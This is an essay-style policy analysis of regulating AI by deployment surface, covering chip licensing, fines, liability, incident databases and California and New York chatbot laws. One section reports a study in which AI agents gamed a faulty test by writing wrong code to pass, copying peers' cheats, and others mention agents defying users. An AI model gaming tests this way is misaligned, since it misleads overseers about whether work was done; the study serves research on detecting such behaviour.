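*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes several controls for specialised AI chips. Each chip could have a list of other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also need a licence for a fixed amount of computation, so that a regulator could switch off a model by refusing to renew the licence. A third control would make the chip behave differently, or stop working, outside an approved location.

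One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within roughly 1,000 km of the server. Regulators might detect chips smuggled abroad this way, but they could not tell whether a chip was running a chatbot or helping to control a power station.

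Chip controls suit large clusters much better than individual machines. *Keep the Future Human* would require stricter verification for clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second. A robot running a model with 30 billion parameters at 50 tokens per second needs about 3 × 10¹² operations per second (two per parameter for each token), less than 1/300,000 of that threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include the robot would also cover many home computers. And if a drone's chip stopped whenever it failed to renew its licence, a lost connection could bring the drone down.

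Aguirre expects objections about privacy, so he suggests that regulators receive only usage data, with no access to the models or their users' data. He also concedes that faster chips would bring smaller clusters under the rules. Only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate at first, which would make enforcement easier but give those companies, and whoever issues the licences, a great deal of power over the companies' competitors.

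Device makers could use a simpler version of the same technology. Many phones already start only operating systems that the manufacturer has approved. A care-home robot could likewise run only models with an approved digital signature, and this check would work even if the model was open-weight and the robot was offline. It would stop a care home from casually installing an untested model, but it would not stop a skilled owner from replacing the robot's computer. It would involve little surveillance. The greater danger is that a manufacturer would approve only its own models and prevent independent repairs, so an outside body should decide which models qualify.

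### Provider terms and fines

Contracts can already limit where a model is deployed. The acceptable-use policy for Meta's Llama 3 models prohibits using them to operate critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery. Meta could sue a company that advertised a forklift operated by Llama 3, but it can't see what people do with their downloaded copies. A company that hosts its model can enforce its terms more effectively by monitoring accounts, though this reduces customers' privacy. It still has to rely largely on customers to describe their products honestly, and it may be reluctant to cut off a large customer. It could also use safety terms to exclude a customer that competes with it.

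Fines give companies a reason to comply even when nobody is monitoring them. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. In each case, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small businesses. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but companies cannot yet be fined under the high-risk rules, which were postponed.

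A fine deters a company only if it expects the authorities to find the breach. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a €60 million fine for breaking the high-risk rules. If the authorities catch one such breach in 20, the expected fine is €3 million, so a company that cared only about money would not spend €5 million on compliance. More inspections would raise the expected fine but also expose more business records, and possibly personal data, to officials. Small companies face lower maximum fines, but the paperwork takes up a larger share of their budgets. Fines also do little to deter an anonymous developer abroad who publishes a modified model and has no European business to lose.

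### Strict liability

Aguirre proposes strict liability (liability without fault) for AI that is strong in all three of the properties he identifies, and would make everyone responsible for such a system jointly liable. A resident injured by a care-home robot could then collect full damages from the model's developer, which would have to recover the robot maker's share itself. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

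The EU is adopting a milder form of strict liability for a much wider range of products. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims need not prove negligence, but they must normally prove that the product was defective and caused their injury. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial robot can still be liable for the robot.

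Liability does not require an inspector to grade the model beforehand, and insurers may demand tests and records that regulators have not thought of. But liability exposes violations only after someone is hurt, and it fails if the victim cannot trace the injury to an AI. Developers might monitor their customers more closely to reduce their own liability. Small companies could struggle to buy insurance, and a developer held strictly liable for every later use of an open-weight model might decide not to publish it.

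Aguirre regards liability as a quick first step and thinks that preventing large-scale harm will require regulation. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm with $50 million in assets and no insurance caused $5 billion in damage, its victims would recover at most 1% of their losses.

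## Testing whether the limits follow the harm

A regulator could enforce every limit perfectly and still restrict the wrong products. To find out whether it had, it would need to compare its rules with the harm that AI systems actually cause. Three tests would help:

- **Exposure:** do the surfaces that the rule restricts cause more harm per use than those it leaves open?
- **Capability:** on one fixed surface, do more capable systems cause more harm, or less?
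- **Displacement:** does the rule remove harm, or move it to another surface?

A rule can go wrong by closing a safe surface, which deprives people of a useful product, or by leaving a dangerous one open, which gets people hurt. The regulator has to weigh these errors before it has much evidence. If *C* is the harm from closing a safe surface and *D* is the harm from leaving a dangerous one open, closing a surface does less expected harm when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *C*, that threshold is 10%. Weak evidence can therefore justify closing a surface that few people would miss, but closing one that millions rely on requires stronger evidence.

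### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms and near-harms, is the obvious place to start. Its numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 (AI Incident Database). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) sorted the 109 incidents added from February to April into groups, and the next edition did the same for the 148 added from May to July. The table combines some of the smaller groups.

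| Type of incident | February–April | May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud, mostly with faked video or voices | 22 | 27 |
| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 9 | 11 |
| Vehicles, robots, clinical devices and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Software agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Everything else | 43 | 56 |

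Physical systems account for 25 of the 257 incidents, about a tenth. Other counts show a similar pattern. PPC Land (2026) reports that Paligo, a company that sells documentation software, analyzed 1,406 incidents and found that ordinary software caused more of them than vehicles or robots did. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. For deepfakes, the EU AI Act mainly requires labeling, so the largest group of incidents in the tracker falls largely outside the Act's high-risk class.

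These counts can't settle the exposure test because they don't account for how much people use each product. There are far more chatbot conversations than robot deliveries. The groups also mix products with kinds of harm, so a talking toy could belong with the chatbots or the robots. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that lumping such different technologies together makes trends very hard to see.

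The number of physical incidents more than doubled between the two editions, but this doesn't show that machines became more dangerous. Atherton warns that the groups don't measure how often incidents happen, partly because the later batch includes robotaxi cases that the archive gathered from older reporting. Counts from the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects public posts about AI agents defying their users, have a similar problem. It recorded more than 300 cases in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). The observatory says its figures depend on how many people use these tools and are willing to post about them.

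Some incidents also reach the public late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four as critical but took months to discover or disclose them. The total also varies by source. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in its automated news monitor in November, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the number of news stories doesn't show how often AI is used.

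Low counts of harm reports are especially hard to interpret for a restricted surface. Robots may appear in few reports because they are safe, because there are few of them, or because existing rules keep the dangerous ones away from people. Researchers would need to compare places with and without the rule, or the same place before and after it, to separate these explanations. Robotaxis are the best-measured case because their operators record every mile, but even they are usually compared with human drivers rather than with AI on other surfaces.

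### Companion chatbots and talking toys

The most serious harms that families attribute to chatbots came through ordinary text chats. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, first used ChatGPT for help with math homework. He died by suicide in 2025 after the chatbot's coaching isolated him from his family and friends, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026).

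In September 2026 California banned making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot. The ban lasts until 1 January 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some simpler systems, such as voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

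This is close to a capability limit on a form factor. A doll may contain software that plays recorded sentences, but not software that a child could befriend. The relevant capability is social, though, and a model could have it without being good at science or programming.

On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which keeps text chatbots open to minors under conditions that include time limits, mental health resources, safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). California therefore banned AI toys, where the reported harm was milder, but still let minors use text chatbots, which have been linked to deaths. According to Wiener, AI toys had told children how to light matches and where to find knives and pills, and had discussed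 sexually explicit topics. A California State Assembly document arguing for the toy ban gives similar examples, but its most serious case is a 14-year-old in Florida who died after forming a relationship with a chatbot that was not in a toy.

That looks like a failure of the exposure test, but nobody has published the figures needed to run it. Regulators would need to know how many hours children spend with each product and to allow for deaths that would have happened anyway. If 100 million people used a chatbot and died by suicide at roughly the world average of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 10,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The chatbot might prevent some deaths and contribute to others, and a list of individual deaths can't show which number is larger.

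There is still a reasonable argument for the ban. Toys reach younger children, who may be less able to recognise bad advice. Few families yet depend on toys that hold conversations, so a mistaken ban would do little harm. The bill's sponsor, Children Now, told the California State Senate that the pause would give the state time to write safety standards first.

Minors would lose more from a ban on text chatbots, since many use them for schoolwork. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. He worried that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to Newsday. He instead signed a milder law that requires chatbot companies to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to outside help, among other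 duties (CalMatters, 2025).

New York's law restricts how the chatbot behaves. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 the state will prohibit a dozen features when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18. According to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse), these include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, and providers must check users' ages. A company that moved its chatbot from a doll to a phone would escape California's toy ban but probably not New York's law.

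Congress has moved more slowly. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported in June that the House had approved a child-safety package. A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, which included protections against chatbot harms, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

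The difference between the two states' laws matters for the displacement test. If a share *m* of the time children would have spent with AI toys moves to chatbots on phones, the toy ban reduces harm only when

*m* × *h*<sub>phone</sub> < *h*<sub>toy</sub>,

where each *h* is the harm per hour on that surface. If the phone chatbot were twice as harmful per hour, the ban would backfire once more than half of the time moved. For a five-year-old without a phone, *m* may be close to zero. A 14-year-old can switch easily but probably spends little time with talking toys anyway. Researchers could compare children's use of chatbots in California with use in similar states that still allow the toys, though families can buy toys across state lines and serious injuries would be too rare to give a quick answer.

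### People who carry out an AI's advice

A system with only a screen can have physical effects through the people who read it. In January 2026, a double-decker bus driver in Washington state reportedly followed a route displayed by the onboard navigation system towards a low bridge, and the crash injured seven people.

A person can also stop the harm. In another of Atherton's cases, an apparently AI-generated warning of sepsis led staff to consider giving intravenous fluid to a dialysis patient who might not have tolerated it, and a clinician intervened. The bus and the hospital both had a human between the AI and the physical world, so a rule that simply counted human involvement would treat them alike. What matters is the chance *f* that the person acts on a bad output. The harm per use is then roughly

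*p* × *f* × *s*,

where *p* is the chance of a bad output and *s* is the severity of what follows. For software that controls a machine directly, *f* is 1 unless something independent blocks the command.

With *f* at one in ten, an adviser does a tenth as much harm per use as a direct controller that makes the same mistakes. But if it has 1,000 times as many users, it does 100 times as much harm in total. *f* also varies from person to person. A nurse checking a dose has the training and time to object, while a frightened teenager may have neither. If a chatbot draws someone away from friends who would have disagreed with it, *f* rises during the conversation.

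Some people who already intend harm may use an AI to plan it and then act themselves. The archive includes a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, that injured three pupils and that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help. Another entry records an allegation that ChatGPT helped someone plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. Keeping capable models out of robots would not prevent such attacks, because a person can buy supplies, open doors and improvise in ways that few robots can. These reports don't show how much the advice contributed, since the attackers might have found it elsewhere.

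Fraud shows that the AI need not be very capable to do harm either. Prosecutors in Taipei accuse a romance-scam ring of using voice-cloning technology to take at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people, an average of roughly $1,400 each. The victims sent the money themselves, so the software needed no access to their bank accounts. A regulator looking only for powerful models or dangerous actuators would have missed the scheme.

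### When agents learn to cheat from each other

Connecting AI systems to each other can change their behaviour more than a grade given to one system alone would suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work.

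Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. It cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer in order to pass.

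Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could open a shared file of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them in the file still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could read six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the file marked any work as accepted. On one programming problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the overall share of other agents who cheated reached only 12%.

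The network result, including the 44% figure, did not hold on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. It is also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one model for about 80% of the agents and set only programming tasks. The experiments with planted files are stronger evidence of cause, since Vaid could change a single label and leave everything else the same. Nobody was harmed, but if 256 agents were certifying lift inspections, a cheating rate of 2% would mean about five bad certificates per round, and a rate of 30% would mean 77.

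Reading a shared file is one of the mildest kinds of network access, yet an inspector who tested each agent alone would have missed most of the cheating. The surface therefore has to include the other agents whose work a system can see. Some remedies take little effort. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

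The study also serves as a small version of the capability test, because several models worked on the same surface. The figures show how often each model cheated before and after one accepted cheat appeared in the file.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |

GPT-4.1 is much older than the other two, yet its rate after one cheat falls between theirs. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in a related experiment, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So the choice of model can matter as much as the connection, but nothing in these results suggests that choosing by capability grade would have led to the right model. The ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far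 more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The answer to the capability test probably depends on whether the main danger in a deployment setting is the system's mistakes, which call for a minimum capability level, or its skill, which calls for a maximum. Companion chatbots could need either limit, because a more capable one might recognise a crisis sooner but also be harder to stop talking to.

A company could test whether a new model causes more harm than an old one by randomly assigning users to one or the other while keeping the safeguards the same. Deaths would be too rare to compare. If the old model contributed to one death per million users a year and the new model doubled that, the expected number of deaths in a one-year trial with 100,000 people in each group would be 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The company would have to measure more common warning signs, such as how often each model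 mishandled a message from someone in distress.

### Many mild failures or a few severe ones

A surface can be dangerous per use and still cause little harm overall. The expected harm in a year is

*H* = *n* × *p* × *s*,

where *n* is the number of uses, *p* is the chance that a use causes harm and *s* is the severity. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any real product. One severity point stands for a minor harm from which a person recovers within a week.

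| Product | Uses per year | Chance of harm per use | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service with 100 million users | 20 billion conversations | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 care robots | 20 million hours | 1 in 1 million | 50 | 1,000 |
| The same robots, with worse injuries | 20 million hours | 1 in 1 million | 200 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 care robots | 200 million hours | 1 in 1 million | 50 | 10,000 |

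In the first two rows, the chat service does twice as much harm as the robots. The robots would do more harm if each robot injury counted for more than 100 points, or if the fleet grew beyond 20,000. The software is the same in every row, so a capability grade could not predict this change.

From the start, an hour with a robot carries 500 times the expected harm of a conversation, or 50 times that of an hour of conversation if each conversation lasts six minutes. If every robot looks after one resident, that resident faces 5,000 times as much expected harm per year as a chat user. A regulator that wants to protect each individual would therefore restrict the robots first, while one that wants to reduce total harm might start with the chat service.

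The regulator should also ask how much harm a rule would prevent and what people would lose because of it. A safeguard that stopped a third of the chat harms would prevent about 670 points of harm and leave the service running. Shutting down the robots would prevent 1,000 points but deprive 10,000 residents of their help.

An average also doesn't distinguish between harm spread over time and harm that happens all at once. Twenty separate robot injuries a year have the same expected harm as a faulty update that injures 2,000 people once a century. Hospitals could treat the separate injuries as they occurred, but the update might overwhelm them, and a century is too long to wait for evidence of the risk. These are reasons to limit how many robots can receive an update at once, even if the yearly average looks acceptable.

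### The case for restricting surfaces

The best argument for surface rules is that physical harm is often irreversible. A bank can refund a mistaken payment and an engineer can often restore deleted files, but a surgeon may be unable to repair a crushed hand. Waiting for good statistics therefore risks more permanent harm with machines than with most software. In the example above, if a regulator let 10,000 robots run for a year to measure their injury rate, about 20 people would be injured.

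Actuators are also easier to define than intelligence. The measured force of a robot's grip stays the same if the developer replaces the model, whereas Anthropic has had to revise its definition of dramatically faster AI research twice in one year. Similarly, California's toy law defines a toy in one sentence, but its definition of a companion chatbot includes several vague conditions and three exclusions. Even so, the toy definition depends partly on marketing, so a company could avoid it by selling a talking desk ornament to adults and leaving parents to give it to their children.

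Limiting a machine's grip strength, like building a maximum dose into a drug pump, also protects people when testers have misjudged the AI. Such limits are least disruptive when machines are new, because few people depend on them and manufacturers can still change the design.

These arguments apply best to machines that deliver the force or the dose themselves, and much less well to systems that produce text. Deaths linked to chatbots are as irreversible as deaths in a crash, but measuring motors would not have identified the danger, and limiting a robot's arms would not have protected Adam Raine. Adam's Law at least requires a chatbot's operator to alert parents when it detects a threat of self-harm.
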